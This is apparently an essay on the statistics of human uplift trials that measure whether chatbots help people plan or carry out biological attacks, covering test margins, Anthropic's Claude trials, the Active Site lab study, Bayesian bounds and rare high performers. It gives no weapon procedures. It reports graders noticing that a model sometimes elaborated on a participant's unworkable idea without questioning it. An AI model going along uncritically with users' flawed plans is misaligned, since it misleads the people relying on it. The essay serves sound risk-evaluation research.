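The sample size depends on the distance between the margin and the true uplift:

people per arm = (z for alpha + z for power)² × (variance in control arm + variance in AI arm) / (margin − true uplift)²

For a success rate p, the variance is p × (1 − p). With a base rate of 20 percent and no true uplift, the variance is 0.16 in each arm, and the two arms sum to 0.32. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power uses z values of 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. With a margin of 0.10, the required sample size is 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.10², or 198 people per arm.

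An equivalence test needs more participants than a non-inferiority test because chance can push the result past either end of the equivalence range. If the true uplift is zero, each end accounts for half of the 20 percent false negative rate, so the z-value for power rises to 1.28 and the required sample rises to 275 per arm. The next table repeats the calculation for other true effects.

| True uplift | Non-inferiority, people per arm | Equivalence, people per arm |
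|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 79 | 711 |
| 0 | 198 | 275 |
| 2.5 points | 368 | 374 |
| 5 points | 860 | 860 |
| 7.5 points | About 3,600 | About 3,600 |

(These are illustrative calculations using the normal curve, with a base rate of 20 percent, a margin of 10 points, each one-sided test at 5 percent and 80 percent power.)

Choosing a sample size on the assumption of zero uplift is optimistic, since a chatbot that does little harm may still help a bit. If true uplift is half the margin, the trial needs more than four times as many people as it would if uplift were zero. A company that recruited only 198 per arm would then pass about a third of the time, even though its model's uplift is below the margin it set as acceptable.

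### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trials

Anthropic came close to this approach in 2025, when it tested whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. It named an amount of uplift that it considered acceptable and used that as a margin, although it describes human trials as typical of "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its "rule-out" tests are meant to show that a model is below the threshold.

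The first two trials tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with Anthropic employees and one with outsiders recruited through the contractor Sepal AI. Participants had 12 hours across two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic preregistered an average score of 80 percent in the Claude group as a sign of dangerous capability. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, fivefold uplift in a realistic trial would add significant risk, while 2.8-fold uplift or less would keep the risk acceptable.

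The outsiders averaged 24 percent without Claude and 50 percent with it, and the employees averaged 27 and 57 percent, so uplift was about 2.1-fold in both groups. One employee scored 91 percent, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic judged the model far enough from the threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues list the number of participants as not provided, and Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* calls the studies "small".

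Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. This time it reported that each group had 8 to 10 people. It used the same levels as before, 5 and 2.8, which had been on record for months. The table gives the results and two illustrative calculations of how high the true ratio might be.

| Group | Average score | Uplift | Upper limit if ± is the SD | Upper limit if ± is a 95 percent interval |
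|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× | 2.5× | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× | 3.7× | 4.2× |

(The limits are for a one-sided test at 5 percent. They assume nine people per group and use Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval around a ratio of two averages.)

Opus 4's estimate of 2.53 was below the acceptable level of 2.8, but Anthropic said the result was close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter protections. A non-inferiority test would lead to the same conclusion, because the upper confidence limit is above 2.8 on either reading.

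Anthropic did clear Sonnet 4, and here the verdict depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic doesn't explain alongside the scores. If they are SDs, the model passes. If they are 95 percent intervals, it narrowly fails. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, which makes the case for clearing it a bit weaker. (Vaccaro and colleagues list Sonnet 4's uplift as not significant, but that label can't tell anyone whether it was below 2.8.)

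### What the margin should be

Choosing the margin for these tests is harder than doing the arithmetic, and Anthropic's choice drew criticism. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, object in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic never explained where the fivefold threshold came from and didn't publish the scoring rubric. They also point out that five times a control score of 25 percent is 125 percent. If 100 percent is the maximum, no result could have reached the threshold that Anthropic said would add significant risk. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, calls the threshold "absurd" and complains that companies rarely say what results would change their minds.

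I think this criticism is right about the fivefold level but weaker for the 2.8-fold level, which is the one a claim of safety depends on. A 2.8-fold uplift would have meant an average score of 70 percent, which was achievable. Ho and Berg themselves concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding its protections to Opus 4.

A ratio of test scores is still a weak basis for a margin, because it depends on the rubric and the task. Vaccaro and colleagues like ratios because unitless measures allow comparisons between tasks. But when Deloitte updated its rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1-fold to 1.53-fold. Vaccaro and colleagues also list a later Anthropic trial, on reconstructing a virus, in which Opus 4's uplift was 1.82-fold instead of 2.53-fold. It isn't obvious that 2.8-fold should be the limit for both tasks or both rubrics.

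If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, it could easily be luck. With ten people in the control arm and a base rate of 5 percent, that arm has no successes about 60 percent of the time, and a single success in the AI arm would then be enough for that warning.

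Stating the margin in percentage points avoids that problem but has its own. The next table compares a margin of 10 percentage points with a margin of double the base rate.

| Base rate | What 10 points means | People per arm | What doubling means | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Threefold uplift | 59 | 5 points | 489 |
| 20% | 1.5-fold uplift | 198 | 20 points | 103 |
| 50% | 1.2-fold uplift | 310 | 50 points | 26 |

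(These illustrative calculations assume no true uplift, a one-sided test at 5 percent and 80 percent power. They use the normal curve, on a logarithmic scale for the ratios, and are rough where few people succeed.)

On a hard task, a margin of 10 percentage points is easy to meet but allows the success rate to triple, from 5 to 15 percent. On an easy task, a margin that allows the success rate to double is meaningless, because a rate of 50 percent can't more than double. A company that knew roughly how hard its task was could pick an absolute or relative margin, whichever made the test easier to pass. Researchers could guard against this by requiring a result to meet both.

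A better way to choose a margin is to start from the harm it would allow. Suppose that, without AI, the kind of attacker in the trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, and that uplift on the task raises this chance in proportion. The expected toll without AI is 1,000 deaths a year. A 1.5-fold margin would allow up to 500 more, a 2.8-fold margin up to 1,800 more, and a fivefold margin up to 4,000 more. These inputs are invented and people would argue about each of them, but that would be more useful than arguing about whether 2.8 sounds reasonable.

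The assumption of proportionality is probably wrong. When the forecasters who had predicted the Active Site result imagined laboratory success rising from 5 to 25 percent, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose by a factor of about 2.3, not 5. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Anthropic also said that it wasn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

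Other fields have a firmer basis for choosing the margin. The engineering guide recommends basing it on a practical limit, such as an energy budget or a service agreement, instead of a round number. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) calls the choice of margin the most critical and challenging step. Its example compares weight-loss programs and uses a margin of 5.62 pounds, half of a reference figure of 11.24 pounds. Misuse research has no established effect to halve, so somebody has to decide how much extra danger is tolerable.

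The company shouldn't make that decision alone, since a wider margin makes its product easier to release. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit uplift thresholds and require review of models that exceed them. Companies have sometimes left the exact threshold undefined. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* noticed that Anthropic's safety policy did so because the company was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

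### Several margins for one trial

The Active Site trial shows how much depends on this choice. In that trial, 5.2 percent succeeded with AI and 6.6 percent without it. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.3 to 5.4 percentage points, and the upper limit for the risk ratio is 2.2. Both were calculated with the same methods that reproduce the published 95 percent intervals.

| Margin | Upper limit of uplift | Non-inferiority test at 5 percent |
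|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5.4 points | Passes |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | Passes |
| 5 points | 5.4 points | Fails |
| Fivefold | 2.2-fold | Passes |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2-fold | Passes |
| Twofold | 2.2-fold | Fails |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | Fails |

The published 95 percent intervals, with upper limits of 6.9 points and 2.62-fold, lead to the same conclusions. The trial is therefore evidence that the uplift novices got from mid-2025 chatbots was acceptable under Anthropic's 2.8-fold standard, but it isn't evidence that the uplift was acceptable under a standard that forbids doubling the success rate.

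The results on the two scales also seem to conflict about doubling, because the true base rate is uncertain. Doubling a base rate of 6.6 percent would add 6.6 points, which is above the upper limit of 5.4. But if the true rate were 4 percent, doubling would add only 4 points, which the data can't exclude.

The trial did this well partly because the tasks were so hard. Low success rates make it easier to pass a margin set in percentage points. With a base rate of 6.6 percent and no true uplift, a test with a 10-point margin needs only about 76 people per arm, almost exactly what the trial had. The same low rates left the trial with little power to detect a doubling.

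### Trials that fail to find real uplift

Carelessness in a non-inferiority trial can help the researchers get the result they hope for. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, or people in the AI arm don't know how to use theirs, the arms become more alike and the model looks safer. In an ordinary trial, carelessness usually works against the researchers because it hides the effect they hope to find.

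Noncompliance can greatly increase the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot raises the success rate from 20 to 35 percent, and the margin is 10 points. In a well-run trial with 198 people per arm and a one-sided test at 5 percent, the chance of wrongly clearing it is less than 1 percent. Now suppose a third of the control arm cheats and gets the full benefit, while a third of the AI arm gets none. The success rates become 25 and 30 percent, and the chance of wrongly clearing the chatbot rises to about 30 percent. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the diluted 5-point difference, not the true 15-point effect.

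The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed take both problems seriously. One expected cheating to be a much bigger issue than in drug trials, where the control group can't easily get the drug. Another thought complete novices with AI would show little uplift at first but might do well after six months of practice.

An easy task can also hide uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and basic protocols. Participants with model access showed no uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well on every task, and Anthropic didn't treat the result as strong evidence either way. If 95 percent of the control arm succeed, uplift can't exceed 5 percentage points, so a large enough trial will pass a 10-point margin however capable the model is.

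Researchers can address much of this. Those interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest monitoring the control arm, lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the arms physically apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants who cheated can admit it. They also suggest training participants to use AI beforehand. A trial could include a third arm with help that is known to work, such as an expert tutor. If that arm did no better than the control arm, the chatbot's null result would not be reassuring. However, a third arm would increase the number of participants by half.

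A non-inferiority result applies only to the task, model and group of people tested, however careful the trial. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on others. A company that cites such a result as proof that its model is safe has gone beyond its evidence.

### Generous margins

Any trial will pass if the margin is wide enough, and the temptation to choose a wide margin is stronger when the trial is small. With a base rate of 20 percent and 25 people per arm, a company could give itself an 80 percent chance of clearing a chatbot that provides no uplift by choosing a margin of 28 points. The company would then be treating a rise from 20 to 48 percent as too small to matter.

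Choosing the margin after seeing the data is worse, because a company can set it just above the upper limit. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes the general agreement that researchers must fix the margin in advance, and asks whether those who didn't can still use these tests. For a claim of safety, they mostly shouldn't. But they can still publish the upper limit, and readers can compare it with their own margins, as the table above does by applying a stricter standard than Anthropic's to the Active Site trial.

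Registration would also help. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep a secure registry, where independent reviewers could check a study's methods before it starts without making sensitive details public. Researchers would find it hard to justify a 28-point margin to these reviewers.

### Who could afford it

At the Active Site trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a laboratory trial with 198 people per arm would cost nearly $5 million, and one with 860 per arm about $21 million. These are probably overestimates, since many of the costs are fixed, but recruiting that many people would be hard even with enough funding.

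Developers could share the expense. Anthropic was already co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Studies that grade written tasks also cost less than studies that measure success or failure in a laboratory. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 50 people per arm for 80 percent power if the margin is 0.5 SD and there is no true uplift, though an uplift of 0.5 SD is not small.

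A company needs to pass the test only if it wants to say that a model is safe without extra protections. A company that can't afford the test, or fails it, can add safeguards instead, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. This works much less well for a company that publishes its model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If such a company fails the test, it has to run a larger trial, keep the weights private, or release the model without having shown that its uplift is acceptable.

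## The case for Bayesian estimates and bounds

The Active Site trial passes a non-inferiority test with a 2.8-fold margin but fails with a twofold margin, so the verdict depends on a number that people will keep disputing. A Bayesian analyst would instead publish the probability of each amount of uplift. A reader worried about a doubling could look up its probability, and a company with a fivefold limit could do the same for that threshold. In his post for METR, Righetti observes that policymakers want clean yes-or-no answers from a science that is messy and full of caveats. A probability doesn't give them that, but decision-makers can weigh it against the consequences of a decision, which they can't do with a P value.

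A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each amount of uplift was before the study. The prior is multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability of the study's data given each amount of uplift. Rescaling the product so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each amount is after the study. A 95 percent credible interval contains 95 percent of the posterior probability, and a 95 percent upper credible bound is the value with 95 percent of that probability below it. If the prior and the model are reasonable, an analyst can then say that uplift is probably below some number, which a confidence interval doesn't strictly allow.

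Drug regulators have become more open to this approach. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a trial, including ways to "borrow" data from earlier trials. The FDA says such methods may be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients. Uplift studies also have few participants, but researchers have far fewer earlier trials to borrow from.

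### One result and two priors

The primary result of the Active Site trial was a risk ratio of 0.79. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because a halving and a doubling are then equally far from zero. The log of 0.79 is −0.24, and the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.61.

For a prior, suppose the analyst trusts the forecasters, whose median predictions of 12 and 27 percent imply a ratio of 2.25, or 0.81 on the log scale. Give that prior an SD of 0.5, which means being 95 percent sure that the ratio is between about 0.8 and 6. If the prior and the likelihood both follow normal curves, the center of the posterior is a weighted average:

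posterior log ratio = (prior weight × prior log ratio + data weight × observed log ratio) / (prior weight + data weight)

Each weight is 1 divided by the variance, so the prior's weight is 1/0.5², or 4, and the data's is 1/0.61², or about 2.7. The posterior log ratio is 0.39, and its SD, 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, is also 0.39. Converting back to ratios gives an uplift of about 1.5, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.7 to 3.2.

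A skeptic could start from no effect instead, and either analyst could be less sure of the prior. The table shows what happens.

| Center of prior | SD of prior (log scale) | Posterior risk ratio | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 (forecasters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.9 |
| 2.25 (forecasters) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| 1 (no effect) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.3 |

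(These are illustrative calculations using the normal curve.)

If the forecasters' prior has an SD of 0.5, combining it with a trial result that was slightly unfavorable to AI gives an estimate of 50 percent uplift. An analyst who chooses that SD gives the forecasts more weight than the experiment, because the prior receives 60 percent of the total. The prior contains as much information as a trial of about 230 people with the same success rates, while the real trial had 153.

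In a smaller study, the prior largely determines the estimate. Romero-Severson and colleagues had five people per arm, and three people with AI and one without it completed the experiment on the first attempt, a ratio of 3. With the same two priors (SD 0.5), the estimate would be about 2.4 for someone who trusts the forecasters and 1.3 for the skeptic. The prior has nearly 80 percent of the weight, and the normal curve is a rough approximation with so few successes.

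Forecasts are still a better source for a prior than an analyst's hunch, because other people can check them. But Parry and colleagues surveyed three groups with quite different views. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2 and the virologists' a ratio of 1.33. With an SD of 0.5, those priors would give posteriors of about 1.4 and 1.1. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates, yet the ratio their forecasts imply was the closest to the result. (Dividing one median by another is also a shortcut, since the median forecaster for one arm may not be the median forecaster for the other.)

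The forecasters' later answers suggest that an SD of 0.5 is too small for the prior. Once they knew the result, they expected the AI arm of a 2026 repeat to do barely better than the internet arm had. Someone following the formula would have needed a prior with an SD of about 1 to move from 2.25 to a ratio that close to 1. The forecasters changed their minds less about the danger. Of the 65 who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

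Quadrupling the size of the trial, with the same observed ratio, would bring the two estimates as close together as doubling the prior's SD does. The prior matters this much because nine successes contain little information. An analyst who reports only one prior hides how much the estimate depends on it, so a table like the one above is more useful.

### How the pooled model works

Hong and colleagues instead used vague priors, which they called "weakly informative", and drew more data from within the trial. Participants had attempted five tasks: the core three, a pipetting warm-up and a final measurement task. Together, these gave 765 outcomes, including 279 successes, compared with nine successes on the primary outcome.

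The analysis has five steps:

1. Record each participant's success or failure on each task, counting tasks never attempted as failures.
2. Give every participant a skill level that applies to all five tasks. Skilled people then tend to succeed repeatedly, and the model doesn't mistake their successes for independent evidence.
3. Give every task its own difficulty and its own AI effect. The log odds of success are the task's baseline plus the participant's skill, plus the AI effect for people in the AI arm.
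4. Treat the five AI effects as draws from a shared distribution, and estimate its average and spread along with everything else.
5. Use the fitted model to predict successes in each arm, and divide one predicted success rate by the other.

The skill levels matter because success clustered in a few people. If successes on the three core tasks had been independent, about one of the 76 people in the internet arm would have managed all three. Five did. (Part of the clustering came from the rules, since participants needed working cells before they could attempt the virus.)

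Step 4 is called partial pooling. An analyst could estimate each task separately, which is noisy, or assume that AI helps equally with all of them, which is probably false. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on testing language models, describes hierarchical models as a compromise that gives more stable estimates, particularly when some items have much less data than others. The model pulls the estimates toward one another, and those based on little data move the most. In the Active Site trial, the ratio for assembling DNA was 0.85 and the other four were all above 1, so the model pulls the DNA estimate upward.

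Hong and colleagues fitted four models, with or without skill levels and with or without partial pooling, and chose among them by cross-validation. This method predicts each outcome from all the others and scores the model by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. They used a standard approximation that avoids refitting the model hundreds of times. The scores are sums of log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

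| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Skill levels and partial pooling | −309.0 |
| Skill levels, tasks separate | −310.8 |
| Partial pooling, no skill levels | −362.7 |
| Tasks separate, no skill levels | −364.9 |

Cross-validation strongly favors including the skill levels, which raise the probability given to a typical outcome by about 7 percent. Partial pooling raises it by only about 0.2 percent. The scores are therefore good evidence that some novices were better than others, but hardly any evidence that AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on another. The pooled estimate depends on both assumptions.

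### What 1.32 and 1.42 mean

The chosen model produced two headline estimates, and the table sets them beside the primary result.

| Quantity | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Probability of any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (confidence) | |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 (credible) | 77.8% |
| New task of the same kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible) | 85.5% |

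The estimate of 1.32 is for the same outcome as the 0.79, success at all three core tasks. It is higher because AI looked helpful on most of the individual tasks, and those results influence the model's estimate more than the results of the few people who completed all three. In its public summary, Active Site warns that its confidence intervals are wide, then gives a best estimate of between 0.69-fold and 2.4-fold. That range is the pooled model's credible interval, and the confidence interval for the observed outcome is much wider.

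The 1.42 is a prediction for people and tasks that weren't in the trial. It describes success at a single task roughly similar to those in the trial, which Hong and colleagues call a "typical" task. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, mistakenly describes it as a 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but Hong and colleagues measured progress through intermediate steps with a separate model.

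The model of five separate tasks gives an upper limit of 2.62, the same as the upper limit for the observed outcome, which is based on nine successes at the whole sequence. The match is a coincidence, although it makes the number look as though two analyses had confirmed it. The lower limits are far apart, at 0.74 for the model and 0.24 for the observed outcome.

Hong and colleagues call 2.62 a 95 percent credible upper bound. It is the top of a two-sided interval, so only 2.5 percent of the posterior lies above it. A one-sided 95 percent bound, calculated from the published interval, would be about 2.4.

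### Whether effects above 2.6-fold are excluded

In their results, Hong and colleagues describe the bound as "likely ruling out" effects greater than 2.62-fold, but in their discussion they describe it as "excluding" effects over 2.6-fold. The more cautious wording is better, though it also needs qualification.

The conclusion that a large effect was improbable holds up fairly well for the core sequence. The upper limit on uplift is 2.62 from the observed outcome without any prior, 2.35 from the pooled model, and 1.9 with the skeptic's prior. Only the forecasters' prior with an SD of 0.5 or 1 gives a higher limit, and with an SD of 0.5 the probability of more than 2.6-fold uplift is still only 7 percent. These results apply to novices using the chatbots of mid-2025 for eight weeks. A large effect may no longer be improbable, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 AI models give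 better advice, which no statistical model fitted to the 2025 data can account for.

The bound is much less secure for single tasks. The virus production data alone are compatible with a risk ratio of up to 3.3, and the data on the final measurement task with one of up to 4.4. The pooled model can set a tighter upper limit for a new task only by assuming that the five tasks show how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

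We can learn very little about that from the Active Site trial's five tasks, however many people attempt them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with an AI agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Counting all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but treating the 20 tasks as the sample gives 0.073, almost three times as much. More attempts at the same tasks would shrink the first figure toward zero, but the second would still include the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

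A rough calculation shows how wide the possibilities are. The five observed effects differ by less than chance alone would usually produce, so AI may help equally with every task. But a standard 95 percent interval for the SD of the true effects, in log odds, runs from 0 to about 0.8. If it were 0.8, about 15 percent of new tasks with a base rate of 10 percent would have more than 2.6-fold uplift. (This illustration treats the tasks as independent, although the same people attempted all five.)

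When the data contain so little information about the spread, the prior for the spread largely determines how far a prediction for a new task can range. Hong and colleagues' sensitivity analysis compares the four models, not different priors, but their code is public, so anyone can try other priors. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two language models whose true performance differs, yet an ordinary interval for the difference based on three tasks includes zero. A hierarchical model with prior information reduces the noise from a task with few questions. This helps if the prior information is right, but three tasks are too few to check that.

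Cross-validation doesn't settle the matter either. It tested whether the model could predict one person's result on a task from everyone else's results on that task, but the estimate of 1.42 is for a task nobody has attempted. Testing that kind of prediction would require leaving out a whole task at a time, which allows only five tests.

The bound also depends on what counts as a typical task. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so a task with a base rate above 38 percent can't show 2.62-fold uplift. Two of the trial's five tasks, pipetting and growing cells, had base rates above that level, and they supplied 217 of the 279 successes. A low bound for a mix of easy and hard tasks is less reassuring about the hard ones, which are the ones that would stop an attacker.

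AI's effect on a whole project can also differ from its effect on one task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the chance of finishing all three by about 2.9. The increase would be smaller if the same skilled people tended to pass every stage, as they did in the trial. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the participants never combined the tasks into one continuous project. The effect may also be different for computer work. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored more than four times as high as those without it on both a test of practical virology questions (0.28 compared with 0.05) and a coding task (0.78 compared with 0.17).

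Finally, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the tasks after they saw how few people had succeeded, and they label the analysis post hoc. They had decent reasons, and their four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so they probably did not just pick a flattering model. But other analysts might have left out the pipetting warm-up or pooled only the core tasks. A team that registered its model and priors before the next trial would remove most of the doubt about such choices.

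### From a probability to a decision

The probability that uplift exceeds a given limit is the share of the posterior distribution above that limit. The table gives these probabilities for the core sequence.

| Analysis | Any benefit | More than twofold | More than 2.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' prior, SD 0.5 | 84% | 22% | 5% |
| No-effect prior, SD 0.5 | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Pooled model | 78% | 7% | 0.6% |

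(The pooled model's figures for the two limits are approximations from its published interval.)

People who disagree about the prior can see whether their disagreement affects the decision by comparing these probabilities with the threshold in the loss rule for safeguards. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule requires safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds about 1 percent. With twofold uplift as the limit, all three analyses give a probability above that threshold, so the choice of prior makes no difference. With a 2.8-fold limit, only the analysis using the forecasters' prior does. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9 percent, and only the analysis using the forecasters' prior and the twofold limit exceeds it.

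A limit is still crude, because it treats 2.1-fold and tenfold uplift alike. An analyst can instead average the harm over the whole posterior. The invented threat causes an expected 1,000 deaths a year without AI, and that number grows in proportion to uplift. The pooled model's average uplift of 1.32 therefore implies about 320 extra deaths a year, while the forecasters' prior implies about 600 and the no-effect prior roughly none. A government could compare these figures with the cost of the safeguards.

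A good objection from supporters of equivalence tests is that a posterior doesn't limit how often a company clears a dangerous model. Suppose a company runs a trial as precise as Active Site's and clears its model if the posterior probability of more than twofold uplift is below 5 percent. The table compares that rule, under each prior, with a non-inferiority test at the 5 percent level.

| Rule | Chance of clearing a model with no uplift | Chance of clearing a model with twofold uplift |
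|---|---|---|
| No-effect prior, SD 0.5 | 59% | 18% |
| Forecasters' prior, SD 0.5 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Non-inferiority test | 30% | 5% |

(These are illustrative calculations using the normal curve, with a standard error of 0.61.)

With the no-effect prior, the company would clear a model right at the limit almost four times as often as with the test. A company that wants to release its model would therefore find that prior attractive, and could defend it as neutral. Like a strict correction for multiple outcomes, the prior makes it harder for a drug company to show that its drug works, but easier for an AI company to clear its model.

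The FDA's draft guidance addresses the same problem. It covers how to choose success criteria and evaluate a trial's "operating characteristics", which include error rates like those in the table. An AI company could publish the same figures before its trial starts. An outsider could choose the prior, or the company could agree to call a model safe only if the claim holds under a pessimistic one. That standard would be hard to meet in a trial as small as Active Site's, since under the forecasters' prior even a harmless model would pass only 4 percent of the time.

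## The case for looking at individual performers

The Active Site trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 describes an average novice on a typical task, but an attack needs only one person, who may be far from average. Most research on AI assistance measures average gains for typical users. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the concern in misuse research is "worst-case uplift for determined bad actors". Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

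On this view, researchers should ask what the best participants managed with AI and how they did it. That may also be a better use of a small sample. Ten people are too few to estimate an average precisely, but a researcher can watch all ten closely and notice where the chatbot helped one past an obstacle or misled another.

Typical participants may well understate what a determined person could do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. Most participants in the study's written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for performance. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave the control arm little reason to cheat, but it also gave the AI arm little reason to push the models hard.

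A small share of a large group can also be many people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models the risk from lone attackers by multiplying the size of each group by the share of its members who could make a virus. He counts about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. If AI enabled another 1 percent of them to make a virus, that would be 200,000 people, although he assumes only about three in 100 million would try in a given year.

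His model still uses an average, since a success rate is an average of ones and zeros. It shows that the success rate matters more than the mean score, because a rise in the mean score is weak evidence of how many people have crossed a dangerous level of skill.

### How rare effects escape small trials

Suppose AI raises the scores of 5 percent of users by 2 SD and does nothing for anyone else. The average then rises by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 SD. Detecting that with 80 percent power in a two-sided test at 5 percent takes about 1,570 people per arm, 20 times as many as the Active Site trial had. (The few people with large gains also widen the spread of scores in the AI arm, which raises the number to about 1,720.)

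A small trial may not include anyone who responds strongly to AI, even when a larger group of attackers probably would. If a share s of the population responds strongly, the chance that n participants include at least one such person is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is 2 percent, the chance is 18 percent for a trial with ten participants and 87 percent for a hundred would-be attackers drawn from the same population.

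When none of the n participants in a trial succeeds, the true success rate could still be well above zero. The 95 percent upper confidence limit is the rate p at which all n would fail only 5 percent of the time, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| People with AI | Chance of including a 2 percent type | Upper limit on the success rate if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 25 | 40% | 11% |
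| 77 | 79% | 4% |
| 150 | 95% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1% |

(These are illustrative calculations. The limits are one-sided, at 95 percent confidence.)

Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of one in four. If some participants succeed, researchers still have to show that AI was the cause, because some people succeed without it, as in the Active Site trial. Distinguishing a 5 percent success rate from a 1 percent rate takes about 220 people per arm with a one-sided test and 280 with a two-sided test (alpha 5 percent, 80 percent power, normal approximation). Fisher's exact test would need more people.

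### High scores in OpenAI's study

In its GPT-4 study, OpenAI compared average accuracy and also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. In principle only a 10 meant that the step would work, but OpenAI thought that scores close to 10 were also worrying. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was significant by Barnard's exact test, which often has slightly more power than Fisher's exact test in small samples.

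OpenAI also added up each person's high scores across the five tasks and compared the totals. Experts with GPT-4 had more high scores, and OpenAI describes the effect as moderately large, but it was not significant either. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 gave no useful information, because very few people scored that high except on the task of coming up with an idea. (Cutting a 10-point scale in two also throws away information, which makes significance harder to reach.)

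Comparing totals still compares averages. It treats five people with one high score each the same as one person with five, though an attacker has to get through every stage. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only OpenAI's has public data, so other researchers could count the people who scored at least 8 on all five tasks. They would need a large difference between the arms to draw a firm conclusion. If no expert in the control arm had reached that score on every task, at least five of the 25 with GPT-4 would need to have done so for the difference to be significant in a one-sided Fisher's test at 5 percent, since four would give P = 0.055.

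Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, while others used no other resource. OpenAI found that 25 people per arm were enough to include some who relied heavily on the model. But heavy users aren't necessarily skilled, and a type of user who makes up 2 percent of the population would appear in a sample of 25 only 40 percent of the time.

### One outstanding plan among ten

In a trial Anthropic published in April 2026, ten biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defense, had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe using Claude Mythos Preview. Several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the graders had judged even one plan both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, provided the results also stood out from those with earlier models.

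No plan met that standard. Even the best had technical gaps, and the graders thought the overall results were similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

A criterion like this detects common abilities well but often misses rare ones. About 15 percent of such biologists would have to be able to write an outstanding plan with the model's help for ten plans to have an 80 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent could, the trial would find none nine times out of ten. Anthropic's result is therefore decent evidence that the model didn't make outstanding plans routine, but it doesn't show that no biologist could write one.

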